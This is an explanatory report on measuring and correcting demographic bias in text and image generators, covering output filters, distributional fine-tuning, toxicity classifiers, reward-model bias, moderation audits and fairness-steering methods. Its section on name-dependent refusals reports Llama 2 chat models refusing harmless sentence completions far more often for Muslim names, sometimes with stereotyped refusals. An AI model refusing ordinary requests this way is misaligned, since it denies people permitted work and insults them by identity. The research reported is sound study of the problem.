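There is a good reply to the formal argument. Suppose a filter passes every picture of a female CEO and a random one in nine of the pictures of men. For a model that draws 10% women, each draw passes with probability

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2

Half of the pictures that pass show women, so the filter has fully corrected the skew, but the model has to generate five pictures for each one delivered.

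This filter also judges one output at a time, so the formal argument needs to be put carefully. A filter can't correct skew by looking for something wrong with an output, because nothing is wrong with the eight men in nine that this one discards. The missing information is in the number 1/9, and someone had to count many outputs to find it. For any set of groups, the rule is

pass rate of a group = (target share / actual share) / M

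M, the largest ratio of target share to actual share among the groups, is also the average number of draws per delivered picture. These ratios are the importance weights from re-weighting, applied after generation instead of during training. A target of 31% women would take 3.1 draws per delivered picture. Equal shares of younger men, older men, younger women and older women would take 12.5, because only 2% of the pictures show women who look 40 or over.

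Unlike re-weighting, selection requires no retraining and doesn't push the model to memorize the same hundred photographs of women. But both methods also shift other attributes, and 80% of the women in the selected images still look under 40.

If a user wants a set of four pictures, the system can keep drawing until it has two women and two men, without using the 1/9. This takes about 20 draws on average.

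Discarding most of the output on every request wastes a lot of compute. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, built the correction into the model instead. They distinguish pointwise constraints, which every output must meet (such as "every text is about sport"), from distributional constraints, which apply to the average over all outputs (such as "half of the texts mention a woman").

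Write a(x) for the original model's distribution and φ(x) for a feature that is 1 if the text is about a woman and 0 if not. Many distributions have an average φ of 0.5. Khalifa and colleagues choose the one closest to the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and show that it takes the form

p(x) ∝ a(x) · e^(λφ(x))

With several features, the exponent is a sum with one λ per feature. To find λ, the method generates a large batch of texts from the original model, weights each by e^(λφ(x)), and adjusts λ until the weighted average of φ reaches the target. In the CEO example, e^λ is 9, the same nine-to-one ratio as in the filter. The formula multiplies the probability of every text about women by the same number, so it doesn't change how the model writes about women.

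The formula gives the right relative probability for any finished text, but you can't use it to generate text word by word. Khalifa and colleagues therefore train a new model to approximate it. They sample texts from a generator, weight each by the ratio of its probability under the formula to its probability under the generator, and train the new model on the weighted texts. Whenever the new model matches the formula more closely than the generator does, it replaces the generator.

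They tested this on GPT-2, an early language model, after training it to write Wikipedia-style biographies.

| Biographies about | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| *Four professions at once:* | | | |
| Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

The method closed about two-thirds of the gap for women and half of the gap for science, the rarest profession. When the target also required every biography to be about a scientist, the share of women reached only 28.8%, and a quarter of the biographies were still not about scientists. The formula would meet the targets almost exactly, so the shortfall comes from training a model to imitate it. Selecting from the original model's outputs would reach 50% women but would take 6.8 draws per biography.

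Rewarding individual outputs does not fix skew either. A reward for every biography of a woman keeps pushing the model to write more of them, even after they make up half of its biographies. Such rewards can also destroy variety. When Khalifa and colleagues trained models to write very positive text, one model trained to maximize a score for each text produced the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, in all 10,000 samples.

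### What such a correction has to know

Both methods need a label for each output, and small labelling errors can badly distort the results when one group is rare. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of the men as women and 5% of the women as men. Of 1,000 CEO pictures, 100 of which show women, it labels 140 as women, but 45 of those show men. If the filter balances the labels, 50% of the remaining pictures will be labelled as women, but only 34% will show women.

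These filters also need a target share and the user's prompt. The pass rate of one in nine is right only for this model and the prompt "CEO". On "nurse" it would overshoot, just as nine-to-one weights do. For "a pope", a filter set to equal shares would discard almost every correct picture. If one picture in a thousand showed a woman, each delivered picture would take 500 draws on average. Khalifa and colleagues avoided this problem because their model wrote biographies without a prompt, so a single λ was enough.

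Selection makes little sense for decisions about real people. To lower the conviction rate for the dialect from 68.7% to 62.1%, a filter would have to discard a random quarter of the guilty verdicts against its speakers and ask the model again. The conviction rates would match, but chance would decide which defendants had their verdicts reconsidered. It seems fairer to remove the cue, perhaps by putting every statement into the same dialect before the model reads it, although translation could change what the defendant meant.

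## Can output filters add bias of their own?

An output filter adds bias if it wrongly rejects outputs about some groups more often than others. Suppose a filter for sexual images rejects 2% of harmless CEO portraits of men and 8% of those of women. Out of 900 portraits of men and 100 of women, 882 and 92 get through, so the share of women falls from 10% to 9.4%.

That hardly changes who appears, but it matters more to people who ask specifically for pictures of women, because the filter blocks harmless pictures of women four times as often as those of men. The errors may also cluster on certain prompts. If the filter treats bare skin as a sign of sexual content, it might reject 40% of pictures of female swimmers and 2% of pictures of male ones, which would turn an even split into 38% women.

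Small losses can also add up. If a developer trained each new model on the pictures that survived the filter, and each model copied its data exactly, ten rounds would reduce the share of female CEOs from 10% to 5.6%. (DALL·E 2's training filters removed pictures of women disproportionately in a single round.)

### A toxicity classifier and the word "gay"

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues compared ways to make a language model produce less toxic text, meaning rude or disrespectful text that would make people leave a discussion. Their model, built at DeepMind, had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on C4, a public collection of web pages.

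One method removed every training document that scored above a threshold on Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. The strictest threshold removed 78% of the documents.

Another method filtered the outputs. A separate classifier scored each finished text. The system generated up to four texts, stopping as soon as one scored below 0.01. If none did, it returned the one with the lowest score.

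They then generated 25 texts for each of 100,000 prompts, and also tested the models without a prompt. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Method | No prompt | Harmless prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Strictest training-data filter | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| Both | 1% | 1% | 8% |

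The output filter did better than the strictest training-data filter on all three tests. Human raters also found the filtered systems less toxic, so the improvement was real.

After strong filtering, human raters disagreed with most of the high toxicity scores that remained. For example, one text that scored 0.95 advertised lessons in double bass and bassoon. Words for identity groups caused many of the false alarms. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the unfiltered model's outputs, but in 4.1% of its outputs that scored above 0.5. With the strictest training-data filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 outputs and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

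The rise from 4.1% to 30.2% can happen without the classifier getting worse, because as toxic outputs become rarer, its mistakes make up more of what it flags. If it flags 100 toxic texts and 10 harmless ones, 9% of its flags are wrong. If the model then produces only 5 toxic texts and the classifier flags them along with the same 10 harmless ones, 67% are wrong. Stricter filtering with the same classifier would then mostly remove harmless text, probably including a lot of text about gay people.

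### Why a small loss can hide a large bias

Welbl and colleagues also tested whether filtering made the model worse at handling text about or by particular groups. They measured the loss per token, or how badly the model predicts each small piece of a text.

Filtering the training data raised the loss for every group, but by different amounts. Before filtering, the model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Afterwards, it predicted text about female actors less well than text about male actors. Text about Hispanic Americans started with the lowest loss of any ethnic group (3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans) and had the largest increase. The loss also rose more for tweets in African American Vernacular English than for tweets in White-aligned English, the style typical of White users.

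The output filter produced no such pattern. The upper limit on the increase in loss ranged from 0.09 to 0.13 across the groups tested, and was 0.13 for female actors and 0.12 for male actors. With a much stricter version of the filter, the limits were 0.30 for female actors and Hispanic Americans, 0.27 for male actors, and 0.21 for Asian and European Americans.

Anyone who took the first set of figures at face value would conclude that the output filter treated everyone about equally. But Welbl and colleagues proved that this measure can miss even an extremely biased filter. Write c(x) for the probability that the filter accepts a text x, and suppose that c(x) is never below some small number ε. If the system keeps drawing until the filter accepts something, it produces x with probability

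p_filtered(x) = p(x) · c(x) / Z

Z is the average acceptance probability over all texts. It can't be more than 1, so p_filtered(x) is at least ε · p(x). For a text of n tokens, the loss per token is −(1/n) · ln p(x). Filtering can therefore raise it by at most

−(1/n) · ln ε

With 100 tokens and a minimum acceptance rate of 0.01, the limit is 4.6 / 100 = 0.046 per token, whatever the filter does.

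Suppose a model writes biographies of 100 tokens each, and 10% of them are about women. A filter accepts every biography of a man but only one in a hundred biographies of women. The share of women drops from 10% to 0.1%, yet the loss per token on biographies of women rises by only 0.045, a 1.3% increase from a starting loss of 3.414.

The measure misses the bias because it divides the effect of a single rejection among all the tokens in the document, so it misses even more in longer documents. It would be better to count how many harmless texts about each group get through the filter.

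A large gap in loss is still good evidence of bias, so the results for training-data filtering remain valid. The small gaps for output filtering provide little evidence for or against bias.

### What readers noticed

Human readers can detect problems that don't show up in the loss. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of detoxifying GPT-2. One was an output filter that generated ten continuations of a prompt and returned the one a classifier rated least toxic. The other three changed the model's predictions, either by further training or by steering the model as it generated text.

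They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the loss per token, for those three methods only, because an output filter doesn't change the model's predictions. One steering method, PPLM, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities, which adds 0.74 and 1.46 to the loss per token. With another method, GeDi, perplexity on African American Vernacular English went from about three times as high as on White-aligned English to almost 400 times as high as detoxification increased to the strongest setting.

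In the human test, crowdworkers read the first half of a tweet and chose between a continuation from ordinary GPT-2 and one from a detoxified system. The test used 50 prompts in each dialect. All four methods, including the output filter, made the text less toxic. But the continuations lost more quality when the prompt was in African American Vernacular English, especially in how well they stayed on topic. In one prompt, a woman confronts a man who is disrespecting another woman and tells him that she might be a virgin. The output filter selected the continuation "in heaven and wanted to be with him".

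This is direct evidence that an output filter can work worse for speakers of one dialect than for others, but it comes from a small sample and a very old model. Part of the problem was that GPT-2 rarely wrote a harmless continuation of a toxic prompt, so the filter had little to choose from. Welbl and colleagues found in human tests that output filtering barely affected grammar or consistency, but they didn't compare those ratings by dialect.

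Xu and colleagues blame the data used to train toxicity classifiers. The people who label it are often unfamiliar with African American Vernacular English and mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so the names of minority groups appear more often in toxic text, and a classifier can learn to treat the names themselves as a sign of toxicity.

Welbl and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Perspective gave toxicity scores above 0.5 to 27.9% of tweets in African American Vernacular English, compared with 15.4% of tweets in White-aligned English. A filter that rejected every tweet scoring above 0.5 would turn an even mix of the two into one with 46% African American Vernacular English. Some of the rejected tweets may have been toxic, but the classifier also exaggerated differences in model-written text. For prompts in African American Vernacular English,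 the unfiltered model produced at least one high-scoring continuation 72% of the time, compared with 59% for White-aligned English. Human raters gave the two sets of continuations almost identical average toxicity scores, 0.11 and 0.10.

### Scoring images for quality

Some image systems generate several pictures and show the user only the ones a reward model scores highest. The score measures how good a picture looks or how well it matches the prompt. Developers also use reward models to filter training images and to fine-tune generators.

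In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested widely used reward models on sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. Two of the models, HPS and ImageReward, ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the prompt was unflattering, such as "dishonest". A third, VQAScore, ranked White people above Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones.

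Men's faces also tended to score higher for jobs that mostly men do, and women's for jobs that mostly women do. But men scored higher in a substantial number of jobs where women are the majority, and the reverse did not happen. The differences shrank when the pictures included uniforms and workplaces, perhaps because these gave the models more information than a face alone.

A simple calculation shows what this could do to the CEO example. Suppose a system generates two pictures and keeps the one with the higher score. If a woman's portrait beats a man's 40% of the time, the share of women falls from 10% to

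0.1² + 2 · 0.1 · 0.9 · 0.4 = 8.2%

A stronger preference and more candidates would add more bias. If the score always favoured men, a filter that kept the highest-scoring of four pictures from a balanced generator would show a woman only when all four were women, which is 6% of the time.

Abdel Magid and colleagues got their most alarming results from optimization. They started with the random noise from which a generator makes a picture and adjusted it over 100 rounds, each time in the direction that raised the score. This method can find pictures that the generator would almost never produce by chance. They did not measure the effect of choosing among finished pictures. Such selection favors high scores much less strongly, because it can only return pictures that the generator has already made, and keeping the best of four can make any kind of picture at most four times as common.

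Optimizing for PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between pictures, led a classifier to flag more images as unsafe for work. The share flagged rose by 19 percentage points for images of women and 7 for images of men, though the prompts were ordinary, such as a person riding a bike or holding a book.

In another test, the researchers started with noise that produced a person of a known race and gender, then optimized the picture with a prompt that mentioned neither, such as "a photo of a doctor". This often changed the person's apparent race.

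| Reward model | Non-White people who became White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

After optimization with the reward models HPS and ImageReward, more than 80% of the pictures of Black people were classified as White. Pictures of White people almost always stayed White. Optimizing with ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the pictures of women into pictures of men.

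These figures depend on an automatic classifier, which compared each picture with photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender. The classifier was a CLIP model, and HPS is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, so the two may share some errors. But the changes are probably too large for shared errors to explain all of them, and they go in the direction expected from the rankings.

### Audits of moderation services

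Companies that don't build their own filters can rent them. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, audited five automated moderation systems, including OpenAI's and one from Anthropic. They looked only at text that a filter should allow, and calculated for each group

speech suppression = group's false-positive rate / overall false-positive rate

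In the CEO example, the filter wrongly rejects 2.6% of all portraits, so the score is 8 / 2.6 = 3.1 for women and 0.8 for men. A score above 1 means the filter blocks the group's harmless content more often than average.

Text about seven of the nine groups in the study was more likely than other text to be blocked by mistake. The exceptions were straight people and Christians. The seven included men and White people as well as women and non-White people, so part of the problem seems to be that any mention of identity makes text more likely to be flagged. But the reasons for the mistakes also followed stereotypes. The services tended to flag text about disability as self-harm, and text about non-Christian religions as hateful or violent.

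The filters made fewer mistakes on longer text of the kind people create with generative AI than on short social media posts. But they often flagged violence in descriptions of television shows, even when it was mild enough for a PG-13 movie.

A filter can also block too much harmless speech about a group and still fail to protect that group. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries in 2024 to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hatred. They also missed a lot of hatred that used no slurs, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people.

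On one set of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them hateful, Google's service flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Perspective made the opposite mistake on the full collection of statements about minorities, flagging only 1.2% of the harmless ones but missing 75.4% of the hateful ones.

Part of the difference comes from where each service, or its customer, sets the threshold. Lowering it catches more hateful text but also blocks more harmless text. Hartmann and colleagues found signs that poor thresholds caused some of the errors, and recommend that providers give better guidance on setting them. A single threshold can't fix a classifier that gives higher scores to harmless text about one group than to hateful text about another.

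These audits tested classifiers, mostly on text that people or other programs had already written. They show which outputs a filter would wrongly block, but not how much filtering would change a particular chatbot's mix of outputs.

### Refusals that depend on a name

Developers also train models themselves to refuse unsafe requests. This training isn't an output filter, but it can fail in a similar way.

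Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024), in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested this in Meta's Llama 2 chat models, which are now old. They wrote harmless sentences for the models to complete, such as "[NAME] got into the plane to", and inserted names associated with different groups. They then labelled more than 20,000 outputs by hand. These are the refusal rates.

| Model size | Muslim names | White American names |
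|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 22% | 2% |
| 13 billion parameters | 27% | 4% |
| 70 billion parameters | 40% | 26% |

In other cases, the refusal itself was insulting. One model declined to continue a sentence about Mohammed boarding a plane, saying it would be inappropriate to refer to violent acts, but when the name was John, it wrote that he flew to Hawaii. Refusals of this kind made up 9% of the smallest model's outputs for Muslim names and none for White American names.

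Llama 1, an older model without this safety training, never refused, but it gave harmful answers 6% of the time. The training nearly eliminated those answers but replaced some of them with polite refusals based on the same stereotypes. A toxicity classifier rated every output non-toxic, so an output filter built on it would have let those refusals through.

The problem persists in models newer than Llama 2. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that just naming a prominent identity group can make a model refuse a harmless request. Small or regional models often varied more than the most advanced ones in how well they protected particular groups.

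### Can developers train fairer filters?

Most of these errors come from what a classifier has learned about particular groups, and developers can try to teach it something else. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, describe how Google did this for a family of filters that check both users' prompts and chatbots' replies. The method has four steps:

1. A language model looks for identity terms in a training example, such as "male" or "Japanese".
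2. The system picks another term at random from the same category, and the language model rewrites the example with it.
3. People check the new examples and remove bad ones.
4. Each new example keeps the label of the original.

If the filter learns that a harmless sentence about Japanese people is still harmless when it is about Nigerians, the group's name should stop affecting its output. Developers use similar word-swapping to balance the training text of language models, but here it balances the filter's training data.

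The last step doesn't always work, because changing the group can change the meaning. "They run the banks" repeats an old conspiracy theory if it is about Jewish people, but not if it is about Methodists. Zeng and colleagues say that even after the swapping, labels may still differ when one group replaces another, often because of biases in the underlying language model's pretraining data. They also warn that the filters may be too cautious and may miss harm that depends on cultural context. In their tests, ShieldGemma detected harmful content better than several rivals, but they don't report its errors by group, so it isn't clear how much the swapping helped.

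Swapping identity terms also doesn't directly reduce bias against dialects, because a tweet in African American Vernacular English may not mention any group. Developers could instead add the same harmless message in several dialects to the training data, or hire people who speak the dialect to label the data.

More recent results show that the problem is still large but that filters can be much improved. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) tested two current language models as hate-speech classifiers. Given only a written policy, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrongly labelled 41% of non-hateful posts about eight groups as hate speech, and GLM-5.2 wrongly labelled 55%. Adding a playbook of decision rules cut these rates to 17% and 26%. The F1 score, which also counts missed hate speech, rose from 72% to 77% for Gemini and from 69% to 80% for GLM. The playbook was tuned for Gemini but worked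 on GLM without changes.

This is better than raising the threshold, which would normally reduce false alarms by letting more hateful content through. But the improvement was uneven.

| Non-hateful posts about | Gemini's false alarms, policy only | With the playbook |
|---|---|---|
| African people | 60.9% | 34.8% |
| Islam | 57.9% | 21.1% |
| Gay people | 31.0% | 0% |
| Refugees | 23.5% | 0% |
| Women | 13.8% | 0% |

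The improved filter still blocked about a third of the non-hateful posts about African people but none of those about women. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would miss this difference. The figures for single groups are rough, because the test had only 137 non-hateful posts in total.

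## What do side-by-side tests show, and how reliable are the measurements?

Side-by-side tests apply several corrections to the same data or model. They show that a correction often improves one measure of bias while worsening another, and that a method can look excellent in one paper and nearly useless in another. Some of the disagreement comes from errors in the measurements.

### Balanced attributes, unbalanced combinations

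Hirota, Andrews and colleagues compared nine existing corrections on image classifiers in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (2024). The title refers to two limits of re-sampling. Like re-weighting, re-sampling can balance only labelled attributes, so it misses others, such as the colours in a picture or a person's distance from an object. Balancing each attribute separately can also leave their combinations unbalanced, as in this invented set.

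| | Dog and pizza | Dog only | Pizza only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 100 women | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Even if half of the men and half of the women appear with a dog, and half of each with a pizza, a model can still tell the genders apart from the combination of objects. For example, every woman might appear with exactly one of the two, and every man with both or neither. Balancing every combination as well is infeasible, because the 51 labelled objects in the study have over two quadrillion possible combinations and the training set had 28,487 pictures.

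### Nine corrections on the same classifiers

The classifiers had to list the objects in photographs of people from COCO, a public collection of captioned pictures. Hirota and colleagues used two measures of bias:

- Leakage is how much better a second classifier can guess a person's gender from the model's list of objects than from the correct list. The ideal is 0.
- The ratio shows whether the model guesses gender from the surroundings. With the people masked out, it compares how often the model predicts "man" and "woman", dividing the larger number by the smaller. The ideal is 1.

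These are results for ResNet-50, an older image network. Accuracy is mean average precision, where higher is better.

| Correction | Accuracy | Leakage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Adversary | 63.3 | 3.3 | not measured |
| Up-weighting | 64.9 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| Over-sampling | 62.6 | 9.7 | 3.8 |
| Sub-sampling | 58.3 | 12.2 | 2.0 |
| Real and inpainted pictures | 66.9 | 8.1 | 4.6 |
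| Inpainted pictures only | 66.0 | 7.5 | 1.1 |

The adversary removed three-quarters of the leakage and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. On two newer networks, accuracy fell by 5.0 and 6.7 points. The adversary has no ratio because the method uses its own gender predictor, so only one measure shows it winning, and that measure closely resembles what adversarial training optimizes.

On all three networks, up-weighting reduced leakage but made the ratio worse. The ratio doesn't show which gender the model favoured. Since up-weighting makes rarer examples count for more, 9.1 could mean nine women for every man, which would be an over-correction. The ideal of 1 is also debatable, because men outnumber women by 2.3 to 1 in one of the study's test sets, and guesses that matched that mix would count as biased.

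### Painting new people into old photographs

The last two rows show the researchers' own method, which masks the person in a photograph and has a diffusion model paint in a man or a woman, 30 times for each gender. Three automatic checks then rank the results by how well they match the caption and keep the original objects and colours. The best picture of each gender goes into the training set. Every background now appears once with a man and once with a woman, so nothing in it, labelled or not, carries information about gender.

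The guarantee holds only up to the edge of the mask. Human raters judged the objects that people held or stood near to be similar to the original in 57% of the pictures selected using the checks, compared with 9% without them. The checks help a lot, but a repainted woman may still hold something different from the man in the same scene.

Training only on inpainted pictures brought the ratio close to 1 with almost no loss of accuracy. But on OpenImages, a second collection, up-weighting left less leakage with ResNet-50 (13.1, compared with 14.6 for inpainting).

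Mixing real and inpainted pictures worked less well because a model can learn to associate traces of inpainting with women. The mixed set adds a picture of the opposite gender for each original, and COCO has more men than women, so most of the added pictures show women. To test this, Hirota and colleagues inpainted a random body part in each test photograph. For ResNet-50 trained on the mixed set, the ratio of predicted men to women fell from 3.7 to 1.5. For Swin-T, a newer network, it fell from 3.2 to 0.6. The ratio barely changed for models trained only on inpainted pictures. Developers who fill gaps in their data with synthetic images of one group should expect the same problem.

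### Captions

The tests so far are of classifiers. Captioning models are closer to this report's subject because they generate text, although the photograph determines who the text should mention. Leakage here means how much better a classifier can guess gender from the model's captions than from human-written ones.

| Correction | ClipCap leakage | ClipCap ratio | BLIP-2 leakage | BLIP-2 ratio | Transformer leakage | Transformer ratio |
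|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Over-sampling | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Sub-sampling | 4.1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| LIBRA | 0.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Inpainted pictures only | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

Over-sampling made both measures worse on ClipCap and improved both on the other two models, so testing any one model alone would have been misleading. LIBRA, which rewrites finished captions to remove gender stereotypes, reduced leakage but raised the ratio on all three models. Because it edits outputs rather than blocking them, it isn't a test of ordinary output filters.

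The paper's text gives the BLIP-2 leakage for inpainted pictures as 1.2, but its table gives 2.5. If the table is right, LIBRA did better on that measure.

### Steering a picture while it forms

Recent comparisons of image generators mostly test corrections that act during generation. *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential early one. For each picture, the system chooses with equal probability whether to push the denoising steps towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse. The probabilities can be adjusted for a target such as 70/30, and a lookup table can restrict the correction to certain prompts.

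A test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 covered 150 occupations, divided into those that leaned male and those that leaned female. After the correction, the median share of women in each set was within four percentage points of 50%. Some occupations still varied, which the median doesn't show. "Dishwasher" was hard to correct because the model also associated the word with the appliance.

Later methods act on different parts of the generator:

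- *LightFair* retrains the text encoder, the part that turns the prompt into numbers. It moves the representation of "CEO" until it is equally far from typical pictures of men and of women.
- *FairImagen* leaves the encoder alone and removes directions associated with each group from the encoded prompt. It then adds some random variation along those directions, so that people don't all come out looking androgynous.
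- *FairFlow* adds learned vectors to a few internal layers that strongly influence who appears in the picture.
- *EquiSteer* works on the layers that connect the prompt to the picture. It removes any existing signal for gender, then adds one for a randomly chosen gender.

Researchers have not agreed on when to intervene during denoising. LightFair intervenes only after roughly the first quarter of the process, on the grounds that gender appears later, while FairFlow intervenes only in the first 30%. Both report good results, but on generators with different designs.

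EquiSteer also has a gate that checks whether the prompt already specifies the attribute. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompts such as "a male nurse" produced men only about 73% of the time without the gate and 99.5% of the time with it. Loosening the gate balances neutral prompts better but overrides explicit requests more often. On the SANA model, doubling the gate's threshold reduced the average gap from an even split from 15 points to 6.5, but only 56% of requests for a man then produced one.

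### Fairness against quality

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, tested their method and four rivals on two open image models. The fairness score is

F = 1 − Σ |pᵢ − 1/k| / [2(1 − 1/k)]

where pᵢ is the share of group i and k is the number of groups. Equal shares score 1, and a single group scores 0. For two genders this simplifies to 1 − 2 × |share of women − 0.5|. These are the gender results on Stable Diffusion 3.

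| Method | Fairness | Match with prompt | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.707 | 0.749 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.648 | 0.583 | 0.484 |
| Weak Guidance | 0.300 | 0.697 | 0.748 |
| FairImagen | 0.173 | 0.682 | 0.719 |
| BiasNeuron | 0.128 | 0.710 | 0.738 |
| FairFlow | 0.597 | 0.696 | 0.739 |

Fair Diffusion came closest to equal shares but lost a third of its image quality. FairFlow was almost as fair and lost very little image quality, which is the better result for most purposes. A score of 0.597 is still equivalent to a 70/30 split.

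Writing better prompts may be the simplest alternative. *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) includes a baseline in which each prompt names a group by hand, half men and half women. This baseline scored 0.732 on gender fairness, against 0.560 for the FairImagen method. Its images were also of higher quality and matched the prompts about equally well. The paper treats it as an upper bound because writing prompts for every picture is laborious, but a language model can now do that work. Like most fixed rules, the hand-written prompts ignored context. They added women to prompts such as "a middle ages blacksmith", where FairImagen mostly kept men.

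Gender balance is of little use if the images no longer show what the user asked for. In *How Bias Binds* (2025), Li, Chang and Chen tested FairQueue, another generation-time method, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It reduced the average gender skew from 0.69 to 0.03, which is nearly perfect balance. But the score for matching the prompt fell from 0.74 to 0.33, and for nurses it fell from 0.67 to 0.12. They also found that existing methods often fail on more detailed prompts, such as "an assistant wearing a pink hat", because the added details have their own gender associations.

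### The same method in different papers

*LightFair* (2025) reports that its method cut gender bias on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.73 to 0.30, and racial bias from 0.54 to 0.18. In the same test, Fair Diffusion slightly increased gender bias, to 0.79, though other researchers found that it worked fairly well. The scores below use the fairness formula above, with EquiSteer's figures converted to it.

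| Method | Tested by | Image model | Gender fairness before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Diffusion | Gaintseva and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Fair Diffusion | Chen and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Fair Diffusion | Chen and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| FairImagen | Fu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| FairImagen | Chen and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

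The last two rows are the most troubling because both tests used a version of Stable Diffusion 3, the same kind of face classifier and a similar list of occupations, yet FairImagen removed a large part of the skew in one and almost none in the other. FairQueue's results were just as uneven. It nearly eliminated the skew in Li, Chang and Chen's test, but raised fairness only from 0.167 to 0.197 in Fu and colleagues' test.

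This may be partly because authors usually test their own method against rivals. They know how to tune their own method but have to guess at the settings or adapt the code for the others. Chen and colleagues, for example, treated Fair Diffusion as a method that adds instructions to the prompt, though the original steers the denoising. In all four comparisons, the authors' own method had the best overall result among the methods they considered true competitors. This doesn't necessarily make the results wrong, and Fu and colleagues followed good practice by tuning every method on the same development prompts. But a method probably scores too high in its own paper and too low in a rival's.

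Results can also differ within a paper. With default settings on Stable Diffusion 1.5, EquiSteer's average distance from an even split is 5.1 points in the main comparison but 25.3 points in a later test of the gate. The later test used 100 pictures per profession instead of 1,000, but the extra random variation would add only a few points. The larger figure would put EquiSteer behind Fair Diffusion.

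None of the image models in these comparisons is recent, and all are open. The results may not carry over to current commercial generators.

### Correcting more than gender

Fu and colleagues found that correcting gender and race together helped each one less than correcting it alone. Moving from separate to joint correction lowered the gender fairness score from 0.560 to 0.537 and the racial fairness score from 0.389 to 0.320. EquiSteer had mixed results on the image model SDXL, measured by the average distance from equal shares in percentage points.

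| Attribute | No correction | Corrected alone | All four corrected together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 38.1 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| Race | about 18 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Age | 27.6 | 11.5 | 15.8 |
| Body type | 31.7 | 22.0 | 16.2 |

Gender and body type improved further when the system corrected everything at once, while race and age got slightly worse.

These tests measure how well a method handles several targets, but not whether correcting one affects another. Testing for that spillover would require correcting gender alone and then measuring race, which the main results of the four comparisons don't include. *LightFair* suggests that over-correction may move bias from one attribute to another, but only as a possible explanation for competing methods' poor scores.

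### When the classifier is wrong

Nearly all of these figures depend on an attribute classifier. Suppose it labels 98% of women and 90% of men correctly, and a generator produces exactly 50% women. The classifier reports

0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 10% = 54%

The error is as large as the four-point tolerance that Fair Diffusion used to define success, and it grows with the share of men. If 10% of the people are women, the classifier labels 19% as women, so the uncorrected model looks much less skewed than it is.

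Anyone who knows the two accuracies can work backwards:

true share = (reported share − e) / (s − e)

Here s is the fraction of women labelled correctly and e is the fraction of men labelled as women. In the example, (0.54 − 0.10) / (0.98 − 0.10) = 0.50. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung proposed a correction of this kind in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023).

The correction depends on the accuracies used to calculate it. If the classifier really labels 95% of men correctly in generated pictures, the same reported figure of 54% women corresponds to a true share of 53%. Someone therefore has to check a sample of the generated pictures by hand, since accuracy on ordinary photographs may differ.

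Race is much harder to measure than gender. Gaintseva and colleagues compared CLIP, their usual classifier, with GPT-4o, which they had first checked against two people who labelled 600 pictures. CLIP and GPT-4o gave the same gender label at least 98% of the time. But of the people GPT-4o labelled White, CLIP labelled only 26% as White in pictures from SDXL and 5% in pictures from SANA, and it often labelled the rest Latino or Asian.

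| Average racial skew on SDXL | Before EquiSteer | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured with CLIP | 14.5 points | 9.5 points | 35% |
| Measured with GPT-4o | 24.3 points | 8.5 points | 65% |

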